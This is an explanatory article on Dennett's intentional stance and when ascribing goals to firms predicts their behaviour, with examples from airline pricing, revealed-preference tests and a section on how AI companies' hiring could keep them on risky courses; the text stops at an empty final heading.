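# Attributing intentions to organisations: when it predicts what a firm will do, and when it misleads

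## What is the intentional stance?

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expecting it to act as such an agent would. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) named the stance and developed the idea mainly for people, animals and machines, but speakers often apply it to companies too. For example, anyone who believes that an airline cut its fares because it wants to drive a new carrier off the route will expect fares to rise again once the carrier has gone.

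There is little doubt about who has the desire when we say that a person wants something, but "the airline wants its rival gone" could be about at least four things. First, it could be about the people who work in the airline or direct it. Perhaps the chief executive and the head of pricing want the rival gone, and "the airline" is shorthand for them. Second, it could be about the airline itself, as a group agent with goals distinct from those of its members. Third, it could be about the organisational form, which is the way the founders and managers have set the airline up. If the pricing department earns its bonuses on market share, whoever works there will probably cut fares when a rival appears. Fourth, it could be about the speaker's own model of the airline, a simplified picture with one decision-maker and one goal, from which a fare cut follows.

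These readings have different implications when something changes. Suppose the chief executive and the head of pricing both resign. If the sentence was about them, the fare war may end when they leave. If it was about the bonus scheme, low fares should last as long as the scheme does. A goal of the airline's own might outlast both the people and the scheme. If the sentence only described the speaker's model, it implies nothing about what anyone wants, and the speaker can keep or discard the model based on how well it has predicted.

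"Organisational model" can mean an observer's description of an organisation or a way of organising, as in "the cooperative model". "The model failed" could therefore mean that a forecast was wrong or that a cooperative went bankrupt. "Model of the organisation" is a clearer term for the description, and "organisational form" is clearer for the way of organising.

The other word, "intentional", in everyday English describes something done on purpose. Philosophers use it more broadly, for what Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, sum up as "aboutness", which a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg lacks. The term goes back to a Latin verb for aiming or pointing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing it with "intention". Intending is only one of many mental states that have aboutness, along with believing, hoping and fearing.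 If the airline's directors believe that the rival is short of cash, their belief is intentional in the philosopher's sense, even though they did not form it on purpose. Calling a firm an intentional system is therefore a claim about how observers can usefully predict it, not about whether it did some particular thing deliberately.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971) introduced the intentional stance in *Intentional Systems* with the example of playing chess against a computer. A player who knows the program can work out the computer's next move by following the instructions step by step. This is the design stance, which predicts behaviour from a thing's design, assuming that every part works as it should. In principle, the player could also take the physical stance and trace the electrical energy through the circuits until the machine prints a move. This would be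 far too laborious for a whole game, but the physical stance is the right one for breakdowns, such as when a computer doesn't reply because it is unplugged.

By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent could still work out the best move, given the rules, the aim of checkmate and the information available to the machine, and expect the machine to make it. This approach, the intentional stance, assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is good for winning at chess.

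All three stances apply to firms, though unevenly. A company with a flooded warehouse will ship nothing this week, whatever anyone there wants. A company that always pays its suppliers on the last day of the month will probably do so again, and an observer who knows this routine can predict the payment without considering the company's goals. For a firm, taking the design stance means predicting from such rules and routines. The intentional stance is useful when the observer does not know the routines, or when no routine covers the case, as when a new carrier appears on the route.

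Each step from the physical stance to the design stance to the intentional stance makes prediction easier but adds a way to be wrong. Predictions from the design stance can fail if the computer malfunctions, and those from the intentional stance can fail if it malfunctions or if its design is flawed. Dennett regarded the choice of stance as practical. The same person can, without contradiction, treat the computer as an opponent during the game, as a program when rewriting it and as hardware when repairing it.

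On Dennett's account, the intentional stance should be useful where the other two stances are impractical and there is some reason to expect good design. Natural selection provides that reason for animals, but it is less clear what would provide it for a firm. Dennett mentioned economics, whose predictions he thought succeed because individual people are good approximations of the ideal operator in a market. That remark concerns the rationality of individuals, so it leaves open whether an organisation made up of reasonable people behaves like one reasonable person.

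Dennett also warned that a theorist who describes an event in the brain as a "message" has assumed a reader clever enough to understand it, and that somebody must later explain how that reader works. "The airline knew its rival was short of cash" similarly leaves unexplained how the airline knew. Either somebody read the rival's accounts and the news reached the people who set fares, or the fare cut had another cause. Because intentional descriptions assume these abilities without explaining them, Dennett held that a successful intentional prediction cannot confirm any particular picture of how the system works inside.

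### From beliefs and desires to a prediction

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, broke the procedure into four steps: (1) decide to treat the thing as a rational agent; (2) work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose; (3) work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds; and (4) predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs.

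The observer ascribes the beliefs the agent ought to have, rather than looking inside it for its beliefs. These are all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available to it. Ascribing a false belief requires a specific explanation, e.g., that someone trustworthy passed on a mistake. For desires, the observer starts with the basic ones, which for people include survival, food and comfort, and then adds whatever the agent would regard as a means to them. The observer also assumes perfect rationality at first and revises downward as the evidence requires.

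At step (2), an observer attributes to the airline beliefs about the rival's fares and the week's bookings, but none about the colour of the rival's uniforms. Attributing desires at step (3) is harder for an airline than for a person. Biology gives people a fairly standard list of basic desires, whereas an airline might plausibly "want" profit, market share, survival or the approval of a government that owns half of it. An observer who settles on market share will predict at step (4) that the airline will match or undercut the newcomer on the shared route and leave its other fares alone.

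That prediction does not specify the exact fare, which is typical of the intentional stance. Dennett conceded that the strategy cannot predict exactly what a stock trader will buy, though it may let us be very confident that a certain trader will not buy utilities today. In chess, it usually rules out most legal moves but leaves several plausible ones.

Coarse predictions can also form long chains. Dennett imagined the US secretary of state announcing that he was a paid agent of the KGB, the Soviet security service. Nobody has seen this happen, yet an observer can easily predict dozens of consequences: the president confers with the cabinet and relieves the secretary of his duties, reporters write up the news conference, editors comment, and readers write letters. No usable extension of physics or biology could predict that sequence. The observer can infer roughly what each person will know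 and want from the office they hold, so members and organisational form both contribute to the prediction, and the observer never needs to ascribe a mind to the government as a whole.

### Why the lectern does not count

When an intentional prediction fails, people tend to adjust the beliefs or goals they ascribed before they give up on the agent's rationality. With enough adjustment, any behaviour will look reasonable, so the method might seem to fit anything. Dennett raised this problem himself, using the lectern in the room where he was speaking. If the lectern believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to remain there, the rational thing to do would be to stay put, which is what it does.

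The prediction is correct but useless, because everyone already knew that the lectern would not move and chose its "beliefs" and "desires" to fit. The intentional stance is useful only where it gives a predictive gain, meaning that ascribing goals makes predictions more accurate than they would be without them.

Attributing an intention to a firm can add as little predictive power as attributing one to a lectern. If a water company charges exactly the tariff its regulator sets, "The company wants to charge that tariff" fits every bill it has ever sent, but anyone who has read the regulator's decision can predict the bills equally well. The claim about the airline is more useful because it lets an observer predict that fares will rise after the rival leaves, which last month's price list does not show. How much the claim adds depends on what the observer already knows. An analyst who knows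 that the airline's pricing software automatically undercuts every competitor by five per cent, and raises fares when there is none, can predict the same events from the design stance.

This dependence on the observer troubled Dennett. An engineer who understands a thermostat has no need to say that it "believes" the room is cold, and a brilliant enough physicist would have no need to say that people believe things either. Yet it would be odd if whether people have beliefs depended on how much their observer understood. Dennett therefore imagined Martians who can predict Wall Street particle by particle. They foresee the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker dials to order 500 shares of General Motors. But they miss that countless other movements, by him or by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. That regularity exists whether or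 not anyone needs it to make predictions. Dennett concluded that an observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

The reply answers the charge that the pattern exists only in the observer's mind. But anyone who claims that ascribing a particular goal to a firm helps must still state a baseline, meaning what it helps more than.

### How a noisy pattern can be real

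In *True Believers*, Dennett claimed that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts is a believer in the fullest sense. This view, called interpretationism, becomes contentious when philosophers extend it to groups. His *Précis of the intentional stance* (1988) calls anything predictable in this way an "intentional system", "whatever its innards". Many philosophers replied that beliefs must either exist, as viruses do, or be figments.

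Dennett (1991) rejected that choice in *Real Patterns*, using printed patterns of dots as his example. He had a computer print six frames of the same pattern, with random errors added at different rates. The pattern has ten rows of ninety dots, and each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the rows together form five black bars. The bars are nearly perfect in some frames, speckled but still clear in others, and hidden by the errors in the last.

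To decide when the bars are really there, he borrowed a definition of randomness from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, and the frame is random if no shorter message can reproduce it. A frame with a pattern can be sent in a shorter message, such as "ten black, ten white, repeated, except for dots 57 and 88". As errors multiply, the list of exceptions grows, and the bars are no longer there once the message is as long as the dot-by-dot version. On this test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of it. A pattern can therefore be real despite a few exceptions.

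Beliefs and desires are patterns in behaviour, and Dennett compared them with centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that no one could cut out of an object, yet engineers rely on it because it captures how real forces act. He contrasted it with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost, which is equally well defined but has no use. "Fiction" is therefore too weak a word for a useful abstraction, and it is a mistake to look for a belief or desire as if it were an organ. Dennett called his position mild realism.

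The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern visible in behaviour also appears, more cleanly, in the structures of the brain. Dennett answered that many small events can add up to an orderly result without an equally orderly process behind them. The disagreement matters for firms because hundreds of employees, each following local rules, could together produce what looks like a single-minded campaign against a rival, even if they never met to decide on one. The campaign's aim would then be an as-if goal, meaning one that fits the behaviour but that perhaps nobody holds.

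Dennett also concluded, more controversially, that two observers may find different patterns in the same noisy data and both make money betting on them. One uses a crude rule and allows for many errors, while the other works harder and makes fewer. They may even disagree about a momentous case, though both have good records overall, and there may be no deeper fact about which of them has identified the agent's real beliefs. Similarly, one analyst might treat the airline as seeking profit and another as seeking market share. Their predictions would agree in most weeks but differ on whether it will keep a loss-making route. Reading the board's minutes might settle that case, but the analysts would then be leaving the intentional stance to look more closely at how the airline reaches decisions. Some interpretations are still wrong, including any that can be kept only by adding a stranger excuse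 after each failure.

Dennett listed the perfectly rational, perfectly informed trader of economic theory among the idealisations that people accept for convenience. Such a model can be worth using even if it is often wrong, because the accurate alternative would take too long to compute. In *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, Gładziejewski (2025) connects this idea with learning and argues that people build their internal models of the world by extracting real patterns from what they sense. An observer's model of a firm can therefore capture something real in the firm's behaviour even though the observer constructed the model.

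A real pattern in a firm's behaviour may also be due more to its circumstances than to the firm itself. Ungvarsky (2020), in *Fundamental attribution error (social psychology)*, defines the fundamental attribution error as the tendency to overestimate the effect of personality on behaviour and underestimate the effect of the situation. Macmillan's *The Fundamental Attribution Error* points out that explanations by character are sometimes right, because people do have lasting traits. The error lies in giving character too much weight. If the price of fuel had halved in the month when the airline cut its fares, and every other airline had cut fares too, it would be wrong to attribute the cut to the airline's ruthless character rather than to cheaper fuel.

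## When does ascribing a goal to a firm predict what it will do?

Ascribing a goal to a firm improves predictions only where explanations that don't refer to goals are insufficient. For example, cheaper fuel, a pricing formula or habit can explain an airline's fare cut. Whether such explanations are sufficient depends on how long the goal lasts, whether the firm changes its methods to suit the circumstances, whether a simple rule already covers everything it does, and how many exceptions there are.

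### A lasting goal and flexible methods

A goal helps an observer predict next year's behaviour only if the firm is still pursuing it next year. Suppose a discount grocer has undercut its rivals for twenty years, under four chief executives. Anyone who expects it to do the same in a new town will probably be right. A broadcaster whose board chases audiences under one chair and cuts costs under the next is much harder to predict. An observer can explain each policy by some goal, but can identify that goal only after the programmes have changed.

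A firm's goal can last without any member holding it, because it may come from how the firm combines its members' votes. Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, give the example of two people who each have a 50 per cent chance of approving a project. If the firm requires both to agree, it will approve 25 per cent of projects. If either can approve alone, it will approve 75 per cent. Csaszar and Eklund convert each member's preferences into probabilities of approval, combine these according to the firm's decision rule, and work out what preferences a single decision-maker would need to choose as the firm does. Under a unanimity rule, this imaginary decision-maker values each project roughly as the firm's least enthusiastic member does, and so looks more averse to risk than the members are.

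An observer could therefore predict such a firm well by ascribing caution to it, even if none of its directors is cautious. But that caution depends on the voting rule. If the board starts letting any one director approve a project, the firm will begin to look reckless, even with the same directors. This is a mathematical result, which Csaszar and Eklund illustrate with models of competition and contracting, and it doesn't establish how closely real boards follow the pattern.

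The philosopher Pettit (2023) puts "purposive flexibility" first among the elements of group agency. An agent must keep acting to bring about its goals as the situation changes, which usually means changing what it does. This requirement is known as situational robustness. Lasting behaviour alone doesn't meet it, since an object such as a lectern also behaves the same way over time.

A supermarket chain that wants full shelves might pursue that goal robustly, finding other ways to fill them when the usual ones fail. When frost ruins the Spanish lettuce crop, its buyers order from Morocco, and when lorry drivers strike, its managers book space on trains. An observer who knows the goal can predict that the chain will find some way round a port closure, even if it has never faced one. By contrast, a mail-order publisher that posts the same catalogue to the same addresses every September, through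 postal strikes and collapsing sales, is not robust in this sense. Saying that it wants to sell books fits what it does, but an observer could predict the posting just as well from the date.

Robustness also includes responding to evidence, so some failures support ascribing the goal. If the supermarket keeps ordering from a flooded farm for two days because its staff haven't heard about the flood, it is acting as a firm with the same goal and an out-of-date belief would. The goal explains much less if the supermarket keeps ordering for a month after the farmer has telephoned.

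### When one rule is enough

Behaviour can respond to evidence without giving us a reason to mention goals. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. The movements may well bring it food, but one rule linking one kind of stimulus to one kind of movement covers everything it does, so we don't need to add that it wants food or thinks it can get some.

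Bennett compares this with an animal that seeks food in many ways, prompted by different sights and smells. No single stimulus is common to all the situations in which it acts, but in each the animal can do something to get food. Its movements also vary, and have in common only that they tend to get it food. The notion of getting food unites episodes that would otherwise seem unrelated, and Bennett's "unity condition" permits talk of wants and thoughts only when such talk unites episodes in this way. To allow for mistakes, he requires only that each situation resemble, as far as the animal can tell, others in which food was available. For example, an animal that snaps at fly-shaped bark can still be trying to catch flies.

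Unlike Dennett, Bennett would not take the intentional stance towards a thermostat, because "it closes the switch when the temperature falls below 65 degrees" already explains everything it does. Similarly, an insurer that adds 20 per cent to a driver's premium after every claim is responding to evidence, but anyone who knows the rule can predict next year's premium without asking what the insurer wants.

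A mining company that is trying to keep its licences could satisfy the unity condition. It might hire local workers in one district, pay for a clinic in another, take one regional government to court and quietly settle with another. These actions share no single trigger or physical description, but each was likely to help the company keep a licence. An observer who has noticed this can predict that the company will respond if a fifth licence is threatened, but not how it will respond.

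The same reasoning helps in choosing between goals. Bennett asks whether a monkey that gives an alarm call wants its companions to believe that a leopard is near or just wants them to climb a tree. To support the first answer, which is more complicated, an observer needs cases in which the others don't climb trees after the call but still act as if a leopard were near. Similarly, if a brewer has cut its prices only where doing so also raised its profits, its record is equally good evidence that it seeks profit and that it seeks market share. To support market share over profit, an observer needs cases in which the brewer took a loss to gain sales.

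Bennett accepts that his condition is a matter of degree. A long enough set of rules would fit almost any firm's behaviour, but an observer who needs a 400-page manual to make the same predictions they could make from one goal has a good reason to use the goal.

### Errors, and what a firm ought to want

A goal can predict what a firm will do despite a few exceptions. Suppose a hotel chain sets its prices to fill its rooms in 46 weeks out of 50, and the four exceptions have unrelated causes: a typing error, a burst pipe, a manager's illness and a misread calendar. The goal is still a good guide to week 51. If a conglomerate's price decisions fit the same goal in only 27 weeks out of 50, the goal predicts them about as well as a coin toss. The kind of exception also matters. Four exceptions that all fall in the week before the annual meeting suggest that someone is pursuing a different goal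 at that time of year.

In *An Operational Definition of Institutional Beliefs*, Wang, Graf and Werner take three conditions from Dennett's work for experiments on group beliefs. One is tolerance for error, which they keep at about 10 per cent in an accompanying experiment. That cannot be a general standard, because 90 per cent accuracy is impressive when predicting a firm that changes its prices every day and poor when predicting one that changes them once a year.

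Another of their conditions, goal-oriented rationality, requires that the group act effectively towards its goals, even if its reasoning is not always strictly logical. The supermarket with full shelves meets this condition, but the publisher with its catalogue does not. The third, which they call normativity, is Dennett's requirement that the observer start from the beliefs and desires the group ought to have. An observer can work these out fairly easily for a grain merchant in a port where everyone sees the same prices and harvest reports. It is hard to do so for a private company that owns a football club, a vineyard and a loss-making newspaper, because the company might exist to make money, to entertain its owner or to influence elections, and the observer can't tell which from its place in the market.

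Wang and colleagues also count a group as a believer only if treating it as one improves predictions. The philosopher Marvin Backes has challenged the step from such predictions to group beliefs. Whether or not he is right, the requirement matters for forecasting, because a goal can meet all the other conditions and still add nothing to what an analyst could already predict.

### Why competition can make firms look purposeful

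A firm may behave as if it had a goal because people in it are trying to achieve something, or because firms that behaved differently have gone bankrupt. The economist Armen Alchian, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), argued that a market selects firms by the profits they actually make, whether through planning or luck: "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability."

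The Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023) retells Alchian's illustration, in which drivers leave Chicago by randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the moving cars will be the next day, though none of the drivers planned well. If the petrol supplies move to another road, the traffic will soon appear there instead. This happens without any driver changing course, because those who had run out of fuel on the second road can now go on, while those on the first come to a halt.

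In Alchian's phrase, the environment "adopts" the behaviour that suits it, whether or not anyone adapts. Economists find the resulting as-if goal useful because the literal assumption is so demanding. Blume and Easley (2007) observe in *Market Competition and Selection* that most economic models have firms maximising profits with full knowledge of their technology and of prices. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, read Alchian as holding that real firms cannot do this, but that economists can make useful predictions by modelling the survivors as if they did.

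Milton Friedman made the best-known use of the idea in a 1953 essay on method in economics. He noted that leaves on a tree grow roughly where they would if each had deliberately sought the most sunlight, and that an expert billiard player makes shots as if he had worked out the geometry. He argued that businesses likewise behave as if they were maximising their expected returns, since those that fall far short are unlikely to last. Friedman thought economists should judge the assumption by the accuracy of its predictions, not by whether managers make the calculations.

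In *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994), the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn argued that explanations that treat people as rational choosers work best where the environment leaves little room for choice. They concluded that this is why economists have had more success explaining firms in competitive markets than consumers. A manufacturer that overpays for steel may go out of business, while a shopper who overpays for a tin of food can keep doing so. On this view, the interests that an observer ascribes to a firm come mainly from its position in the market, and how well they predict its behaviour depends little on its managers' psychology.

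This supports ascribing a profit goal to a small firm with many competitors. The support is much weaker for a monopoly, a subsidised railway or a company with enough cash to lose money for ten years. Even in a competitive market, Alchian's criterion is only that profits be positive. A wasteful printer can survive in a town where every printer is wasteful, so selection is more likely to stop a firm from doing what loses money than to lead it to the most profitable thing to do. Survival can also depend on something other than profit. A builder that keeps a large reserve in the bank earns less in most years than one that invests everything, but is more likely to survive a slump.

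Selection also takes time, and it works only if successful firms keep doing what made them successful. If the petrol stations moved every hour, knowing where they were now would barely help predict tomorrow's traffic.

The most serious difficulty in predicting a particular firm, though, is that selection acts on whole industries, so a goal can fit an industry without predicting what any one firm in it will do. Imagine a hundred bakeries near railway stations, each with opening hours that its founder picked for no good reason and never changed. After a few years, most of the survivors open at six, in time for commuters, and "Bakeries here want to catch the morning trade" describes the industry well. If one of the stations then closes, we would expect the bakery beside it to change its hours if it had that goal. If selection alone explained the pattern, we would expect the bakery to keep opening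 at six until it failed, and perhaps a different sort of shop to replace it.

Real bakers can see that the trains have stopped. Alchian accepted that people plan, and in his fuller account firms copy successful rivals and learn by trial and error. The more they do this, the better a goal predicts what an individual firm will do, but the prediction then depends on what the firm's members notice and decide as well as on the market.

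### When the staff reject the goal

Hiring and promotion within a firm could also keep it on a financial course that its members would not choose. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a November 2025 post on the internet forum LessWrong, argues that this could happen at AI companies. Its example is a company that must choose between a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of a fifth of its market share. Financially, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy, so a company guided only by its finances would take the gamble. The post describes how the company might do so even if every employee preferred the safer option.

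Hiring can lead a company to take a dangerous gamble. If people's estimates of the danger vary at random, and the company employs only those who think it acceptably low, all of its staff will sincerely believe that the gamble is reasonable. A collective-action problem can have the same effect. Employees who object can expect the company to replace them with someone more compliant, so unless they act together, each has reason to keep quiet. The company might also divide its work so that nobody has all the facts needed to see the risk. Nobody has to plan any of this, since companies that happen to be organised in these ways may do better than others.

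The post offers these mechanisms as possibilities and does not say how strong they are. In the discussion below it, one OpenAI employee gave their impression of the company. They agreed that selective hiring was "very real", because many people who worry about extinction refuse to join or leave under stress. They also said that colleagues justify their work by arguing that someone else would do it anyway, but doubted that keeping teams apart made much difference, and thought that the company rarely dismissed people for caring about the risk. Another commenter added that many employees support risky work because they think a more careless company would gain if theirs went bankrupt, in which case they do not reject the company's course.

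Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that the people in a corporation do not always work toward the same goal. An executive may pass up a profit for the company out of fear of personal legal liability, and corporations that seem determined to survive at one time behave at another as if their executives were lazy. The article acknowledges that some corporations, such as tobacco companies, have done great harm to outsiders, but considers it unusual for a corporation to pursue its own interest against the personal interests of all its executives, directors, employees and shareholders.

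The two arguments are compatible. In the LessWrong post, selective hiring and divided work keep employees from seeing a reason to resist the financial goal, and the threat of replacement discourages those who do see one. The executive in Arbital's example sees a strong personal reason to resist. A financial goal should therefore predict a firm's behaviour best when the firm can divide a decision into small steps that each look harmless to the person taking them and help that person's career. It should predict worst when one identifiable executive has to sign something that could lead to prison. Neither source tests this against any company's record.

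### A test for profit maximisation

An analyst who has records of a firm's prices, purchases and sales can check whether they fit the goal of maximising profit. This method comes from revealed preference theory, in which economists infer what someone prefers from what they choose, without a theory of what goes on in their head. Wang and colleagues regard revealed preference theory as a way to apply the intentional stance.

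The test compares the plans that the firm chose in different periods, where a plan is a combination of what it produced and what it used. At each period's prices, the plan chosen in that period must earn at least as much as every other plan in the record. The economist Hal Varian named this the Weak Axiom of Profit Maximization. If *p* stands for the prices in a period and *y* for the plan, with outputs counted as positive and inputs as negative, then for every pair of periods *t* and *s*:

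*pₜ · yₜ ≥ pₜ · yₛ*

Suppose a firm sells its product for 10 a unit in each of two periods. In the first, it pays a wage of 5 and uses 8 units of labour to produce 10 units of output. In the second, it pays a wage of 8 and uses 5 units of labour to produce 8 units of output.

| Prices | Profit from the plan chosen then | Profit from the other plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period (output 10, wage 5) | 100 − 40 = 60 | 80 − 25 = 55 | Pass |
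| Second period (output 10, wage 8) | 80 − 40 = 40 | 100 − 64 = 36 | Pass |

Both checks pass, so the record is consistent with profit maximisation. It would not be if the firm had produced 9 units in the second period with the same 5 units of labour. At the first period's prices, that plan would have earned 90 − 25 = 65, more than the 60 earned by the plan the firm chose in the first period.

The failure counts against the goal only if the firm could have used the second plan in the first period, so the test assumes that technology has not changed. If the firm bought a better machine between the two periods, it could not have used the more productive plan earlier. The test also assumes that the firm cannot influence prices, which is unrealistic for a firm large enough to do so.

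Passing the test can be weak evidence that a firm is pursuing the goal. A firm that always repeats the same plan will pass, because its record contains no other plan that could have earned more. Like the lectern, it fits the goal just by staying as it is. The test is also easy to pass when there are only a few observations with similar prices, whatever the people in charge were trying to do.

The test becomes more informative when an analyst uses it to make a forecast. Suppose the analyst has data only for the first period, and the wage has just risen to 8. The firm's new plan must earn at least 36 at the new prices, or the firm should have kept the old plan. It must also earn no more than 60 at the old prices, or the firm should have chosen it before. Together these conditions imply that the firm will use no more than 8 units of labour. If it uses 5, output must be between 7.6 and 8.5. The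 goal rules out many plans but still leaves more than one, so to predict an output of exactly 8, the analyst would need to know more about the firm.

Real records contain errors, so the size of a failure matters too. A firm that earned 60 when it could have earned 65 gave up about 8 per cent of its possible profit. If this happens once in fifty periods, profit may still be the best single guide to the firm's behaviour, but if it happens whenever a certain department sets the price, that department is worth examining.

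### Inside an airline's pricing

In *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2024) took that closer look at a large US airline, which gave them access on condition that they not name it. In a working paper on the same research, they describe two years of data on nearly 300,000 flights over 470 domestic routes. They had the bookings, fares, demand forecasts and website searches, and the code of the program that controls which fares are on sale.

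Three departments supply this program with information. Network planning decides where the airline flies and with how many seats. The pricing department sets a menu of possible fares for each trip, and revenue management forecasts how many people will want to travel at each fare. The program then works out how many seats to offer at each fare. The researchers found from job advertisements that all major US airlines divide the work this way, as do many hotels, cruise lines and car-rental firms.

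The program follows a rule of thumb that has hardly changed in 25 years. In the simplest case, the airline sells a cheap fare to leisure travellers, who book early, and an expensive fare to business travellers, who book late. If the fares are $100 and $400, the airline should hold a seat back as long as the chance of selling it to a business traveller is greater than 25 per cent (100/400). The airline's version extends this rule to many fares. It treats all future demand as though it would arrive at once, prices each flight separately, and leaves out competitors' fares.

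A prediction that an airline will match a rival's sale can therefore fail even when people at the airline want to match it and try to. The pricing department can add a $50 fare to the menu, but if the seats are forecast to sell for more later, the program will put none on sale at $50.

The working paper's benchmark is a unitary actor, meaning a single decision-maker with accurate forecasts who sets every fare to maximise revenue over the whole booking period and allows for passengers switching between its flights. The airline's actual fares differed from this benchmark. By revenue management's own estimates, the lowest fare on the menu was too low in 98 per cent of cases, so a higher fare would have raised more revenue despite losing some passengers. Revenue management cannot change the menu, so its analysts inflate their forecasts, which leads the program to hold back cheap seats. Forecasts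 exceeded actual bookings by 15 per cent on average, and by nearly 25 per cent early in the booking period. With this adjustment, the airline sold seats too cheaply on 38 per cent of flights, by the same estimates.

The researchers found that the department filing fares it should not and the department inflating its forecasts were both doing about as well as they could, although from outside their behaviour might suggest incompetence or office politics. They estimated passenger demand on 39 routes where the airline had no non-stop competitor, and used the real program to simulate one department changing its ways while the other did not. When the pricing department removed the fares that seemed too low, revenue fell by about 5 per cent, because the department had been setting fares to suit distorted forecasts. Reducing the inflation of the forecasts also lowered revenue, and increasing it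 by more than half would have raised revenue by less than 1 per cent.

A model in which each department seeks profit for the airline but controls only its own part of the process could therefore account for fares that the unitary model could not. The researchers could compute the unitary model only for routes with at most two flights a day. On those routes, it overstated revenue by 14 per cent. It also understated the benefit to business travellers by 23 per cent, because its fares were too low early on and too high near departure. On busier routes the calculation was too large, which is also part of the reason the airline relies on a rule of thumb.

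The study also shows that holding on to an ascribed goal and adjusting everything else to fit it can lead to false beliefs about a firm's customers. Economists often assume that a firm has set its prices optimally and work backwards to what its customers must be like. When Hortaçsu and colleagues did this for an airline, they estimated that a 1 per cent rise in fares would drive away about 4 per cent of passengers. Without the assumption, the estimate was about 1 per cent.

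The airline can still be said to have wanted profit. Its departments had that aim, and the researchers found no sign of conflicting incentives in the performance measures they saw. A profit goal would also lead us to expect fares to rise as departure approaches, and on average they rose by more than 70 per cent over the last 120 days. But the more detailed prediction, that the airline would choose the fares one well-informed decision-maker would have chosen, was wrong. The departmental model did better by combining two stances: it represented the program using its code, and ascribed goals only to the departments that used it.

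The comparison is a limited test of prediction because the researchers fitted both models to fares that the airline had already charged and did not use either to forecast new ones. They also tried only a few of the changes that each department might have made. Their departmental model needs internal data that a rival or a regulator would rarely have. For rough forecasts, an outsider with only published fares might still do best by assuming that the airline's goal is profit.

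### Measuring the predictive gain

A forecasting contest can show whether ascribing a goal to a firm helps predict what it will do. Imagine a ferry company that decides each month whether to change its fare. Before each announcement, four forecasters write down their predictions. The first ascribes no goal and always predicts that the fare will stay the same. The second ascribes a profit goal to the company and predicts a change whenever fuel costs or bookings have made a different fare clearly more profitable. The third relies on knowing that the commercial director hates changing fares in the holiday season and that the finance director presses for a rise before the annual accounts. The fourth uses both the profit goal and the knowledge about the directors. All four must settle their methods in advance, so that nobody can explain away a failed forecast by giving the company a new goal afterwards.

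Over twenty months, the company changes its fare six times.

| Forecast | Changes predicted (of 6) | False alarms (in 14 months without a change) | Correct months (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as last time | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Profit goal | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Key members | 4 | 1 | 17 |
| Key members and profit goal | 5 | 1 | 18 |

The profit goal correctly predicts two more months in twenty than "same as last time", a predictive gain of 10 percentage points. For someone who already knows the directors, adding the goal improves the forecast by only one month, or 5 points. "Same as last time" is right in 70 per cent of months but predicts none of the changes, so a passenger who wants to know when to buy a season ticket would care more about the column of changes than about the total.

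Suppose the commercial director then resigns, and there are three fare changes in the next ten months. Forecasting "same as last time" is right in seven of those months. Forecasting from the profit goal is right in eight, catching two of the changes and raising one false alarm. Relying on the old directors' habits is right in only five. Over the full thirty months, the profit goal is now ahead, with 24 correct forecasts against 22 for the key members and 21 for "same as last time". Knowledge of individuals gave better forecasts while they were in charge, but the profit goal remained useful after the staff changed.

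The lead could still be luck. The profit goal and "same as last time" gave different forecasts in only nine of the thirty months, and the goal was right in six of them. Tossing a coin in those nine months would do at least as well about a quarter of the time. If the goal continued to be right in two-thirds of the months when the forecasts differed, it would take about thirty such months to reduce that chance to one in twenty. At the same rate of disagreement, that would require more than eight years of monthly fares. Scoring each of the company's routes separately could shorten that time, provided that the fares on different routes did not all move together.

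## Does successful prediction show that a firm has intentions of its own?

A forecaster who predicted the ferry company's fares for thirty years by ascribing a profit goal to it would have every reason to carry on. The company would count as an intentional system, but it is a further question whether the company itself wants profit, in addition to whatever its directors want. The best-known argument that it does has two premises:

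1. Anything that observers can reliably predict from the intentional stance has beliefs and desires.
2. Observers can reliably predict some firms from the intentional stance.

If both premises are true, those firms have beliefs and desires.

The first premise is interpretationism, and anyone who accepts it doesn't need to show that the firm has a brain. People who object that firms have no brains are assuming that a belief must be a particular kind of physical state. Most philosophers of mind dropped that assumption once they allowed that two differently built things could believe the same thing. A critic can still reject interpretationism altogether, but that dispute is about minds in general. The objections specific to firms come from people who grant the first premise, at least for the sake of argument, and doubt that it applies to groups.

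In *Organizations as true believers*, the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen (2002) supported the second premise with two examples. When petrol prices rise, we can predict that the Ford Motor Company will discount its large vehicles, because it wants to avoid losing money on them and believes people buy fewer of them when petrol is expensive. We can also explain gunfire during a naval blockade by reading the navy's published rules of engagement. The rules set out the conditions under which the navy will fire at anyone it believes to have hostile intent. Tollefsen took the rules to embody the navy's own rational point of view.

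Ford is a better example than the navy because an observer who predicts the discount has no rule to consult and must reason from a goal and a belief. The navy's behaviour can be predicted largely from its rules, so that prediction is close to one from the design stance. Someone must still judge whether an approaching boat is hostile, but presumably an individual officer does that.

### An earlier route through the organisation chart

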